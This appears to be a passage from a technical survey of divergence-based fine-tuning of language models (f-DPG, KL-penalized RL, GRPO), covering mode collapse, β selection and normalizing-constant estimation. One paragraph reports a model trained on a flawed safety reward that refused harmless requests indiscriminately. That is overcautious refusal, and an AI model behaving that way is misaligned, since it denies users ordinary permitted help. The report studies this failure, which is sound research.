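| Response | Ratio u | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.478 | 0.478 | −0.738 | −0.5 | −0.303 | −0.617 |
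| 2 | 1.299 | 1.299 | 0.262 | 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 1.299 | 1.299 | 0.262 | 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.279 |
| 4 | 3.531 | 3.531 | 1.262 | 0.5 | 0.818 | 1.758 |

To compare the updates, we subtract each column's average under the policy and multiply by how often the policy samples each response. Every divergence then lowers response 1 and raises the other three, but they divide the increase differently. Response 4, the rarest, gets 48% of the total increase with forward KL, 35% with α = 0.5, 34% with Jensen–Shannon, 26% with reverse KL and 10% with total variation.

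With total variation, response 4 gets the same pseudo-reward as responses 2 and 3, so its share is small only because the policy rarely samples it. The reverse-KL update is identical to the REINFORCE update on the plain reward at the first step, because log u equals the reward minus log Z while the policy still equals the base model. After that step, the two updates differ.

### Covering the target or concentrating on part of it

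The pseudo-rewards explain why forward KL is called "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) lists "zero-avoiding" and "inclusive" as other names for mass-covering behaviour, and "exclusive" for mode-seeking behaviour. Kruszewski and colleagues also call reverse KL "zero-forcing", because it pushes the policy's probability towards zero wherever the target's is zero.

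For filtered targets, Kruszewski and colleagues split the α-divergence into two parts that correspond to these behaviours. Let V be the probability that a response from the policy passes the filter, and let π_V be the policy's distribution over its passing responses alone. Then

D_α(π||p) = (1 − V^α) / (α(1−α)) + V^α × D_α(π_V||p)

The first part is called the leakage penalty because it depends only on how much probability the model assigns to failing responses. The second part measures whether the passing responses have the right probabilities relative to each other.

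Their example has three possible responses, and the filter rejects the middle one, so the target is (0.5, 0, 0.5). An even policy, (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), gives the two passing responses equal probability, as the target does, but produces the rejected response 34% of the time. A lopsided policy, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), produces the rejected response only 10% of the time but produces one passing response eight times as often as the other. At α = 0.5, the even policy's divergence is 0.75, all of it from leakage, the probability given to the rejected response. The lopsided policy's divergence is 0.58, of which 0.21 comes from leakage and 0.37 from the wrong proportions between the passing responses.

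| Policy | α → 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 3.47 | 34.07 |
| Lopsided: (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 10.32 |
| Nearly collapsed: (0.01, 0.1, 0.89) | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 10.58 |

The even policy is closest to the target for small α, and the lopsided one is closest for large α. As α approaches 1, the leakage penalty grows roughly as (1 − V)/(1 − α), while the rest of the divergence stays finite. Minimizing the divergence is then almost the same as maximizing the pass rate, and proportions matter only when policies have the same pass rate. At α = 0.99, the nearly collapsed policy scores only slightly worse than the lopsided one, even though it almost never produces one of the two correct responses.

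A loss of diversity can also come from the target rather than the divergence. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that in reward maximization with a KL penalty, the reward, the base model and the strength of the penalty determine the target, which may be concentrated on a few responses. In the four-response example, the tilted target at β = 0.1 gives response 4 a probability of 99.96%, so even a perfect fit would almost never produce the other three.

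The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) raises a different objection, that the usual intuition assumes a policy with a single mode, whereas a pretrained language model has many. In its account, reverse KL can move one mode towards the target without disturbing the model's older knowledge, while forward KL spreads the policy over the whole target and takes probability away from the old modes. But the book compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which differ in the source of their training samples as well as in their divergence. f-DPG samples from the policy whichever divergence we choose, so the argument may not apply to it.

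### When the best policy depends on the divergence

If some parameter setting makes the policy equal to the target, every divergence in the first table that is finite there has its minimum of zero at that setting. The choice of divergence can therefore change which policy is best only when the family of policies is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the target.

Strictly speaking, this is true of every standard language model with a filtered target, since the model gives every response a nonzero probability. This alone is a minor problem for divergences other than reverse KL, because a flexible enough policy could still bring them as close to zero as we like. Misspecification matters more when the policy cannot represent some dependency in the target.

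As a small example, suppose a response consists of two tokens, each A or B, and a filter accepts it only if the tokens match. The base model is uniform, so the target gives AA and BB a probability of 0.5 each. The policy draws the two tokens independently, choosing A with probability q each time. It produces AA with probability q², BB with probability (1 − q)² and a mismatched pair with probability 2q(1 − q). A real language model conditions the second token on the first, so it could learn this target easily, but it might miss longer dependencies. The independent draws represent that limitation.

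Forward KL is −log 2 − log(q(1 − q)), which is lowest at q = 0.5. At that value, the policy produces AA and BB equally often, but half of its output is invalid. This is an instance of a general theorem that *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* states for exponential families, the distributions of the form exp(Σλφ) up to scaling. Within such a family, the distribution with the smallest forward KL has the same average features as the target. The only feature this policy can adjust is the number of As. Target responses contain one A on average, so q must be 0.5, and no parameter controls whether the tokens match.

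Reverse KL is infinite for any q strictly between 0 and 1, because the policy then produces some mismatched pairs. It is finite only at q = 0 and q = 1, where the policy always passes the filter but produces just one of the two valid responses.

Total variation equals 2q(1 − q) for q between 0.293 and 0.707, and it rises as q moves outside that range. Its minimum is 0.414, at q = 0.293 and q = 0.707. At q = 0.707, the policy gives AA its target probability of 0.5, gives BB only 0.086, and produces mismatched pairs the remaining 41% of the time.

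Jensen–Shannon has the same value, 0.216, at q = 0.5 and at q = 0 or 1. At q = 0.5, the policy spreads its probability evenly over twice as many responses as the target does. At q = 0 or 1, the target spreads its probability over twice as many as the policy does. The values are equal because these cases differ only in which distribution is the policy and which is the target, and Jensen–Shannon is symmetric. Between these points the divergence is higher, with peaks of about 0.234 near q = 0.13 and q = 0.87. With small gradient steps, a policy that starts between the peaks moves to q = 0.5, and one that starts outside them collapses to q = 0 or 1.

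| Divergence | Best q | AA | BB | Mismatched | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Reverse KL | 1 (or 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Total variation | 0.707 (or 0.293) | 0.50 | 0.086 | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| Jensen–Shannon, covering | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.216 |
| Jensen–Shannon, collapsed | 1 (or 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.216 |

The values in the last column are on different scales, so they do not rank the divergences.

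For the α-divergences, the sum in the formula is proportional to q^(2α) + (1 − q)^(2α), and the divergence is lowest where this expression is highest. The maximum is at q = 0.5 when α is below 0.5, because the exponent is then below 1, and it moves to q = 0 and q = 1 when α is above 0.5. At α = 0.5, the expression equals 1 for every q, so the divergence is about 1.17 for every policy in the family and has no gradient with respect to q. Raising α past 0.5 therefore switches the best policy abruptly from covering to collapse.

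These ties and the abrupt switch depend on the target being exactly even. Suppose the target gives AA probability 0.6 and BB 0.4. Forward KL is then lowest at q = 0.6, where 48% of pairs are mismatched. Jensen–Shannon falls steadily from 0.219 at q = 0.5 to 0.164 at q = 1, so its best policy always produces AA and never BB, which makes up 40% of the target. Even with a 51:49 target, the collapsed policy has the lower Jensen–Shannon divergence, at 0.210 against 0.216 for q = 0.5.

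With the 60:40 target, the α-divergences offer a gradual choice. For α below 0.5, the best q satisfies

q/(1 − q) = (0.6/0.4)^((1−α)/(1−2α))

This gives q = 0.60 as α approaches 0, 0.65 at α = 0.25, 0.77 at α = 0.4 and 0.90 at α = 0.45. Over the same range, the share of mismatched pairs falls from 48% to 18%. At α = 0.5 and above, the best policy produces only AA.

Jensen–Shannon is therefore not always a compromise. Its pseudo-reward is moderate for each response, but its best policy here is one of the two extremes. Total variation gives an intermediate policy on both the even and uneven targets, while the α-divergences with α below 0.5 do so only on the uneven one.

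### Reverse KL with a tilted target

In practice, training with reverse KL uses a tilted target, which keeps the divergence finite by giving failing responses a small probability, but the collapse can still happen. Suppose that in the two-token example a matching pair earns a reward of 1 and a mismatched pair earns 0. At β = 1/3, the tilted target gives AA and BB a probability of 0.476 each, but the policy that minimizes reverse KL has q ≈ 0.93 or q ≈ 0.07. At q = 0.93, it produces AA 86% of the time, BB 0.5% and mismatched pairs 13%.

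For β of 0.5 or more, the best policy stays at q = 0.5. At β = 0.5, the target passes the filter 88% of the time, but the policy passes only half the time. When β is below 0.5, the policy can raise its pass rate only by giving up one of the two valid responses.

Dymetman carried out a larger calculation of this kind. The responses are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the filter requires the first and last tokens to match, which they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. About 35% of the base model's samples pass. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, so the third token cannot depend directly on the first.

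Dymetman minimized reverse KL to the tilted target for a range of β. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, which a bigram model can produce by copying. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one sequence. The policy gave almost no probability to the six valid sequences that contain more than one distinct token, although the filtered target gives them about 49%. For small β, the policy's total variation distance from the filtered target settled near 0.67, compared with 0.37 for the best bigram policy Dymetman found.

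The bigram policy with the lowest forward KL to the filtered target does not collapse, but its outputs pass the filter only about 39% of the time, barely more than the base model's. The example therefore does not show that forward KL is the better choice for someone who needs valid output. Dymetman notes that there is still no precise theory of which divergence gives which guarantees when the policy cannot match the target.

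### Differences in the path of training

Two divergences with the same optimum can still differ in how training approaches it and whether training reaches it. Go and colleagues tested a case in which the policy family contains the target. They started from a copy of GPT-2 that had been further trained on film reviews, and used the original GPT-2 as the target. With reverse KL, the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell sharply early in training, then recovered as the policy converged on the target. The early loss of diversity therefore came from the path training took rather than from the optimum.

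Training may not recover the target even when the policy family contains it. Dymetman repeated the three-token calculation with a policy that could look at both earlier tokens, which made the family large enough to contain the target. For small β, gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed, because the steep early gain from passing the filter drew the policy towards a single valid sequence. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

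The path training takes also matters when interpreting experimental results. Go and colleagues found that Jensen–Shannon training often reached a lower forward KL than forward-KL training did. Since no policy in a family can have a lower forward KL than the one that minimizes it, this result must come from how training proceeded, for example from noisy gradients, rather than from the optimum.

Kruszewski and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the two effects in language models, but leave it for future work. α would start low, which encourages coverage, and rise gradually during training. If the final policy were more diverse than one trained at the final α throughout, the path would matter. If it were equally diverse, the difference between low and high α would more likely come from their optima.

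## How the method relates to reward maximization with a KL penalty

Most fine-tuning with rewards maximizes an objective that mentions no target distribution:

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π||a)

The first term is the policy's average reward. The second penalizes moving away from the base model, and β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence. Dymetman traces this objective to work on optimal control in the 2000s. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, combines a reward and a penalty in the same way, although some recent projects drop the penalty.

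### One objective, two forms

Maximizing J is the same as minimizing reverse KL to the tilted target. The earlier formula for KL(q||p), applied to the policy, is

KL(π||p) = KL(π||a) − E_π[r(x)]/β + log Z

The first two terms on the right are −J(π)/β, so

J(π) = β [ log Z − KL(π||p) ]

Z does not depend on the policy, so of any two policies, the one with the higher J has the lower reverse KL to p. The equivalence therefore also holds when the family of policies is misspecified.

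In the four-response example with β = 1, the target reaches the maximum J, which is log Z = 0.738. The base model's KL penalty is zero, so its J is its average reward, 0.55. Its reverse KL to the target is 0.188, and subtracting this from log Z gives the same J (0.738 − 0.188 = 0.55). A policy that always produces response 4 has a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 20 ≈ 3.00, so its J is about −1.00, lower than the base model's.

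The gradients match term by term. Differentiating J gives

∇J = E_π[ ( r(x) − β log(π(x)/a(x)) ) ∇log π(x) ]

because the extra term from differentiating log π(x) inside the average is −β times the average of ∇log π(x), which is zero. The f-DPG pseudo-reward for reverse KL, with the tilted target written out, is

−f′(π(x)/p(x)) = r(x)/β − log(π(x)/a(x)) − log Z − 1

Multiplying by β turns the first two terms into the bracket in ∇J. The other two are constants and act only as a baseline. Go and colleagues conclude that standard KL-penalized training is f-DPG with reverse KL. The factor β affects only the step size. At β = 0.1, the f-DPG form takes steps ten times as large for the same η. Because log Z is part of the baseline, this version of f-DPG doesn't need an estimate of the normalizing constant.

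The result is older than language models. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Dymetman notes that physicists know the tilted distribution as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that Ziebart derived the case of a uniform base model for reinforcement learning in 2010. According to Dymetman, the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered these results.

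Conversely, any target p that can produce every response is the tilted target for the reward r(x) = β log(p(x)/a(x)). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses such a reward, which is positive for responses that the base model produces less often than p does and negative for those it produces more often. A filtered target would need a reward of minus infinity for every failing response, so KL-penalized training can't target it exactly.

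Practical algorithms don't always maximize J as written. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and standardizes each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei et al., 2026) analyses an idealized version with very large groups and no clipping of the updates. Each round then has a tilted target with the standardized reward in place of r. If the current policy passes a prompt 1% of the time under a 0-or-1 reward, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the effective β is about a tenth of the nominal β.

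### Fitting the same target with another divergence

Once we have written down the tilted target, we can fit it with divergences other than reverse KL. Go and colleagues fit a target of this kind, built from a sentiment classifier's scores, with all four of their divergences. As shown earlier, the choice of divergence can change the best policy only if the policy family is misspecified. In that case, maximizing J gives the policy that minimizes reverse KL.

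*Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example with target (0.05, 0.70, 0.25) and only two available policies, A = (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) and B = (0.20, 0.05, 0.75). Minimizing reverse KL selects B (0.969, versus 1.708 for A), while minimizing forward KL selects A (1.172, versus 1.503 for B). (The paper swaps the names "forward" and "reverse".) Choosing A instead of B lowers J by 0.739β. The paper concludes that fitting the target with a different divergence from the one in the penalty is often suboptimal.

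That conclusion depends on J being the right measure of success. Neither policy is good, because A gives 15% to the response that should have 70%, and B gives it only 5%. Someone who wants that response to stay available has a reason to prefer A despite its lower J.

### Changing the penalty changes the target

Another way to bring a different divergence into training is to put it in the penalty:

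J_f(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β D_f(π||a)

This looks like a small change, but it gives the objective a different optimum. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must leave J_f unchanged, so r(x) − β f′(π(x)/a(x)) must have the same value Λ for every response the policy can produce. With f(t) = t log t, solving for π(x) gives the tilted target. With f(t) = −log t, which makes the penalty the forward KL from the base model to the policy, it gives

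π(x) = β a(x) / (Λ − r(x))

Λ is the constant, larger than the maximum reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, derives this optimum and points out that it belongs to a different family of distributions from the tilted target. The next table gives both optima for the four responses.

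| Response | Base a(x) | Reward | Reverse-KL penalty, β = 1 | Forward-KL penalty, β = 1 | Forward-KL penalty, β ≈ 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.239 | 0.234 | 0.295 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.390 | 0.264 | 0.315 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.195 | 0.132 | 0.157 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.177 | 0.370 | 0.233 |
| Average reward | 0.55 | | 0.94 | 1.14 | 0.94 |

At the same β, the forward-KL penalty more than doubles the probability of response 4. The last column uses a larger β, chosen so that the average reward equals that of the tilted target. Even then, the forward-KL optimum gives more probability than the tilted target to the best and worst responses, and less to the two in between.

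Training with a forward-KL penalty also differs from fitting a target h by forward KL. The gradient with the penalty weights each sample by r(x) + β a(x)/π(x), whereas the gradient of the fit uses h(x)/π(x). These weights can't agree for every policy unless the reward is constant. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a forward-KL penalty has the mass-covering behaviour of a forward-KL fit.

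Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, replace the reverse-KL penalty with a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. They focus on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Training on yes-or-no rewards usually raises pass@1 but can push pass@k for large k below the base model's, which suggests that the model has lost some of its ways of solving problems. They attribute the drop to the reverse-KL penalty.

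In their implementation, no prompt gets both the reward and the penalty. They have the initial model attempt each training prompt eight times. Prompts that it almost always solves go into one set, where the loss is only the divergence from the initial model. The rest go into another set, where training maximizes reward with no penalty. For each prompt in the first set, they draw one more response and keep the prompt and response only if the response is correct. Each kept response is therefore a sample from the filtered target. The forward-KL version thus amounts to a forward-KL fit to the filtered target on the easy prompts and plain reward maximization on the hard ones.

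Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write SQL queries and tested on two benchmarks: Bird, which matches the training data, and Spider, which covers other kinds of database. "Greedy" is the accuracy when the model always picks the most probable token.

| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
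| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL on easy prompts | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon on easy prompts | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL perform almost equally, and all four trained models have a lower pass@16 than the base model. The two differ more on unfamiliar material. On six sets of mathematics problems, the SQL-trained models averaged 61.0 with forward KL and 48.5 with reverse KL, compared with 60.4 for the base model and 52.4 for GRPO.

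Li and colleagues conclude that reverse KL narrows the model, but their comparison changes the source of the samples as well as the direction of the divergence. The forward-KL runs rehearse stored correct answers from the initial model, while the reverse-KL penalty is averaged over the current policy's own samples. The rehearsal may account for much of the benefit. The reverse-KL penalty also did worse on mathematics than no penalty, which is odd because it pulls the policy towards a base model that did well there.

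*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found the opposite ranking with the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems. A reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward-KL one, probably because forward KL kept the policy's entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. So the better penalty seems to depend on the task and on whether one measures single attempts or many.

The f-GRPO method of Haldar and colleagues instead uses an f-divergence between a distribution of above-average responses and one of below-average responses.

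### Yes-or-no rewards and small β

Suppose the reward is 1 for a response that passes a check and 0 for one that fails. Without a penalty, as noted earlier, every policy that always passes earns the same reward. With a penalty, a policy that always passes has

J(π) = 1 − β KL(π||a)

so J ranks such policies by their closeness to the base model, and the filtered target comes first for every positive β. However, the differences shrink with β. In the four-response example with a filter for rewards of at least 1, the filtered target has a divergence of 0.69 from the base model, and the policy that always produces response 2 has 1.20. At β = 0.001, a typical value in practice, the gap in J is about 0.0005. An improvement of 0.05 percentage points in the pass rate is worth as much as keeping the other two correct responses.

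Let A be the base model's pass rate and μ the pass rate of the tilted target. Tilting multiplies the probability of every passing response by e^(1/β) before rescaling, so it multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor:

μ/(1 − μ) = e^(1/β) × A/(1 − A)

Taking logarithms and solving for β gives

β = 1 / [ log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A) ]

If the base model passes 1% of the time and the target should pass 90% of the time, β = 1/(log 9 + log 99) ≈ 0.147. If the base model already passes half the time, the same target needs β ≈ 0.455. Dymetman argues that developers should choose the target pass rate μ, which has a clear meaning, and compute β from it after estimating the base model's pass rate A on a batch of samples.

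When many prompts share one β, the target's pass rate on each prompt depends on the base model's pass rate. At β = 0.147, samples from the target pass 99.9% of the time on a prompt where the base model passes half the time, but only 8% of the time on a prompt where the base model passes once in 10,000 attempts.

As β falls to zero, μ rises to 1 and the tilted target approaches the filtered target. The total variation between them is 1 − μ, and the forward KL from the filtered target to the tilted one is log(1/μ), or 0.105 when μ is 0.9, so both go to zero. But the reverse KL, from the tilted target to the filtered one, is infinite at every positive β, because the tilted target always gives failing responses some probability. KL-penalized training can therefore approach the filtered target only through a series of tilted targets.

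If the policy family contained all these tilted targets and training always found the optimum, lowering β would be harmless. Dymetman's argument about collapse concerns families that don't contain them. For two policies π and π′ with pass rates μ_π and μ_π′, J prefers π′ when

μ_π′ − μ_π > β [ KL(π′||a) − KL(π||a) ]

For small enough β, any advantage in pass rate wins, however far π′ is from the base model. An example with five responses shows this. The base model is (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), and the first three responses pass, so the filtered target is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). Dymetman compares four candidates:

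| Candidate | Pass rate | KL(π‖a) | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.05 | J at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered target | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| Always response 1 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.977 |
| Near the filtered target, with 7% failures | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| Concentrated: (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.98 | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.968 |

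The third candidate keeps the passing responses in the right proportions, and its total variation from the filtered target is 0.07, compared with 0.54 for the concentrated candidate. The two differ by 0.05 in pass rate and 0.782 in divergence, so J is higher for the concentrated candidate when β is below 0.05/0.782 ≈ 0.064. When β is below about 0.019, J is higher for the policy that always gives response 1 than for either candidate.

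The filtered target beats all of them at every β in the table. The ranking of the others matters only if the policy can't get close to the filtered target, which Dymetman argues is usually the case for language models. A model can repeat one correct response by learning a single token at each position, but to match the filtered target it has to get the probabilities right wherever correct responses branch. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

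The prediction holds in the earlier experiment with three-token sequences, where the first and last tokens must match and the policy conditions only on the previous token. The next table shows the policy that training found alongside the pass rate of the tilted target, which follows from the formula above with A ≈ 0.35.

| β | Target's pass rate | Policy's entropy | Policy's most probable sequences |
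|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many |
| 0.2 | 98.8% | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |

Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 barely changed the target. Its pass rate rose by about one percentage point, and the valid sequences kept their proportions. But the policy went from three sequences to one. The filtered target has an entropy of about 2.0, so most of the diversity the policy lost was still present in the target. As β fell, the policy's total variation distance from the filtered target first decreased, as the policy dropped invalid sequences, and then rose sharply. A moderate β therefore worked better than a very small one, even when the goal was to match the filtered target.

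Dymetman reports the same pattern for other randomly drawn base models. An example this small demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in a large language model.

### The dispute over the cause of collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues place the blame on the target, which, as noted earlier, may itself be concentrated on a few responses. For any two responses, the tilted target satisfies

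log( p(x₁)/p(x₂) ) = log( a(x₁)/a(x₂) ) + ( r(x₁) − r(x₂) )/β

If the base model gives two responses the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the target makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as probable. In one simulation, a common response has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1. By the formula, the two should be equally probable at β ≈ 0.132. In the simulated policy, the rarer response became the more probable one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

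They also argue that the usual contrast between mode-seeking and mass-covering divergences comes from policies that are too simple for their target. When they fit a single bell curve to a two-peaked target, minimizing reverse KL placed the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL spread it over both. When the policy had a free parameter for every outcome, minimizing either divergence recovered both peaks. They conclude that coverage depends mainly on the base model's probabilities, the scale of the rewards, and β, and less on the type of KL.

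This is compatible with Dymetman's analysis because the two start from different assumptions. GX-Chen and colleagues assume that the policy is flexible enough to match the target and that training finds the best solution, while Dymetman assumes that the policy can't match the target. Which cause matters more depends partly on the reward.

The explanation of GX-Chen and colleagues is hard to avoid when rewards are graded and β is small, because small differences in reward then become enormous differences in probability. It explains less when rewards are yes-or-no, because the formula then keeps correct responses in the base model's proportions at every β. A rare correct response stays rare in the target, but no rarer relative to other correct responses. The target's pass rate on each prompt is also at least as high as the base model's, so its pass@k is too. If a trained model's pass@k falls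 below the base model's, the target can't be the cause, at least on the prompts used in training, so the cause must be an imperfect fit or the way that training on some prompts affects others.

One of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments supports this. They asked the language model Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that is either 1 or 2 and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. With ordinary KL-penalized training, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model preferred. The tilted target gives 1 and 2 in the same proportion as the base model, so it can't explain a run that settles on 2, and it explains a complete collapse onto 1 only if the base model almost never answered 2.

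Their remedy is to change the target. For every response whose reward is above a threshold, they replace the reward with

r(z) + β [ log a(z) − log a(x) ]

where z is the good response that the base model finds most probable. In the tilted target, the a(x) in front then cancels, and all good responses become equally probable. With this reward, many runs on the integer task gave 1 and 2 about equally often, under either type of KL penalty. This shows that reverse KL is compatible with diverse output when the target is diverse enough. It doesn't show that the original target had caused the collapse, since a more even target may simply counteract an imperfect fit.

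A third diagnosis is that reward maximization itself causes the problem. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* had already observed that maximizing reward without a penalty turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to do so. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability the policy gives that outcome. The original distributional policy gradient weights samples by P(x)/π(x), and this remedy has the same form with the reward in place of P(x). It is therefore a kind of distribution matching, with a target proportional to the reward.

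### Errors in the reward

All the divergences are limited in the same way, because they measure the distance to a target that someone has already specified. If the reward is wrong, the target is wrong too, and a better fit reproduces the error more closely.

If a learned reward equals the true reward plus an error e(x), the tilted target contains an extra factor exp(e(x)/β). For example, if a reward model gives response 3 in the four-response example a reward of 2 instead of its true reward of 1, the response's target probability rises from 0.195 to 0.397 at β = 1, and from 0.169 to 0.601 at β = 0.5. A smaller β therefore magnifies errors in the reward just as it magnifies real differences. Errors in a filter also carry over into its target. If 1% of the base model's responses are correct and another 0.5% are wrong but pass the filter, a third of the filtered target consists of wrong answers.

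Haldar and colleagues ran into such errors when they trained Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests. They had no exact check for safety, so they used a reward model trained on human preferences. With GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to refuse indiscriminately, even turning down a question about how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint. Their f-GRPO method scored better than GRPO for nearly every divergence they tried. But adding human preference data directly to the training loss raised the combined safety and usefulness score for all six divergences and both model sizes, because it provided better information about what people want, which changing the divergence can't do. For the smaller model, f-GRPO scored between 27 and 35 alone and between 41 and 55 with the added data.

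The natural test for f-DPG would be to train on one reward and measure the result with a second, more trustworthy one. No such test has been found. In the sentiment experiment, Go and colleagues score the trained policies with the same classifier that defines the target, and their other main metrics measure closeness to the target, distance from the base model and diversity. Their summarization experiment comes closest to an independent check, since the summaries also became more similar to human-written ones not used in training.

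To test their modified reward, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user conversations with one reward model and evaluated it on different prompts with a larger one. On the larger reward model, the base model scored 1.17 and the ordinary methods scored 1.28 and 1.32. Training with the modified reward gave scores of 1.45 with a reverse-KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward-KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.1, even though its scores on the training reward were no higher than those of the better ordinary method.

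## Running the training: the normalizing constant, noise and rare successes

The gradient formula averages over every response the policy might produce. A training run instead averages over a batch of a few hundred or a few thousand responses, and it also has to estimate Z. Most of the practical difficulties come from these two approximations.

### The training loop

The policy starts as a copy of the base model, and a second, frozen copy stays in memory to score responses. Each round has six steps:

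1. Sample a batch of responses from the policy.
2. Score each response. Compute log π(x) with the policy and log a(x) with the frozen base model, then run the check or the reward model to get P(x).
3. Average P(x)/π(x) over the batch and use the result to update the estimate of Z.
4. Compute the ratio u = P(x)/(Zπ(x)) for each response and, from it, the pseudo-reward.
5. Subtract the baseline from each pseudo-reward.
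6. Multiply each result, as a constant, by ∇log π(x), average over the batch, and move the parameters in that direction.

Step 2 uses logarithms because the probabilities are too small to store. In one experiment by Go and colleagues, responses of up to 40 tokens had an average log-probability of about −159. That is a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point.

Those experiments used small models, and the longest run took about two days on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 rounds, with four responses to each of 128 problems per round. They used four A100 graphics processors, plus 28 CPU cores to run the proof checker.

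### Estimating Z

Step 3 uses importance sampling to turn the sum over all responses into an average over the policy's samples:

Z = Σ P(x) = Σ π(x) × P(x)/π(x) = E_π[ P(x)/π(x) ]

The estimate is correct on average for any policy that can produce everything the target can. Z stays the same while the policy changes, so estimates from earlier rounds remain valid. Go and colleagues therefore keep a running average over every sample since the start of training.

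The estimate of Z becomes more accurate as the policy approaches the target, because P(x)/π(x) then approaches Z for every response. Suppose the base model passes a filter once in 1,000 attempts. At the start, a batch of 2,048 contains about two passing responses, and the standard error of the estimate is 70% of Z. Once the policy passes half the time, with passing responses in the same proportions as the target, a batch of the same size gives a standard error of 2.2% of Z.

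A collapsed policy makes the estimate of Z misleading. In the four-response example with the filtered target, Z is 0.5. If the policy produces response 2 in 99.9% of samples, almost every sample gives P(x)/π(x) ≈ 0.30. The missing 0.2 comes from responses 3 and 4, which are rarely sampled but have ratios in the hundreds. The estimate therefore stays near 0.30 for long stretches and jumps when one of them appears.

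How much an error in Z matters depends on the divergence. For forward KL and the α-divergences, the error multiplies all the centred pseudo-rewards by the same factor, which only changes the step size. For reverse KL, Z affects only the baseline. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon are more sensitive. With the tilted target in the four-response example, responses 2 and 3 start with a ratio of u ≈ 1.299. If the estimate of Z is 30% too high, their ratios fall just below 1, and total variation lowers their probabilities when it should raise them.

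Go and colleagues tested whether estimating Z affects training, using a tilted target that favours texts containing the word "amazing". For this target, Z = 1 − s + s·exp(1/β), where s is the share of the base model's texts that contain the word, so they could compare the estimate with the true value. The estimates converged to the true value for all four divergences, and training with the true Z did not give significantly different results. This was a fairly easy test, since "amazing" appears in about one text in 1,000.

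When the target includes a filter, the algorithm as Go and colleagues published it leaves the first updates undefined. The estimate of Z is zero until a response passes the filter, so P(x)/Z is zero divided by zero. An implementation has to skip these updates or set a minimum for Z.

### A separate Z for every prompt

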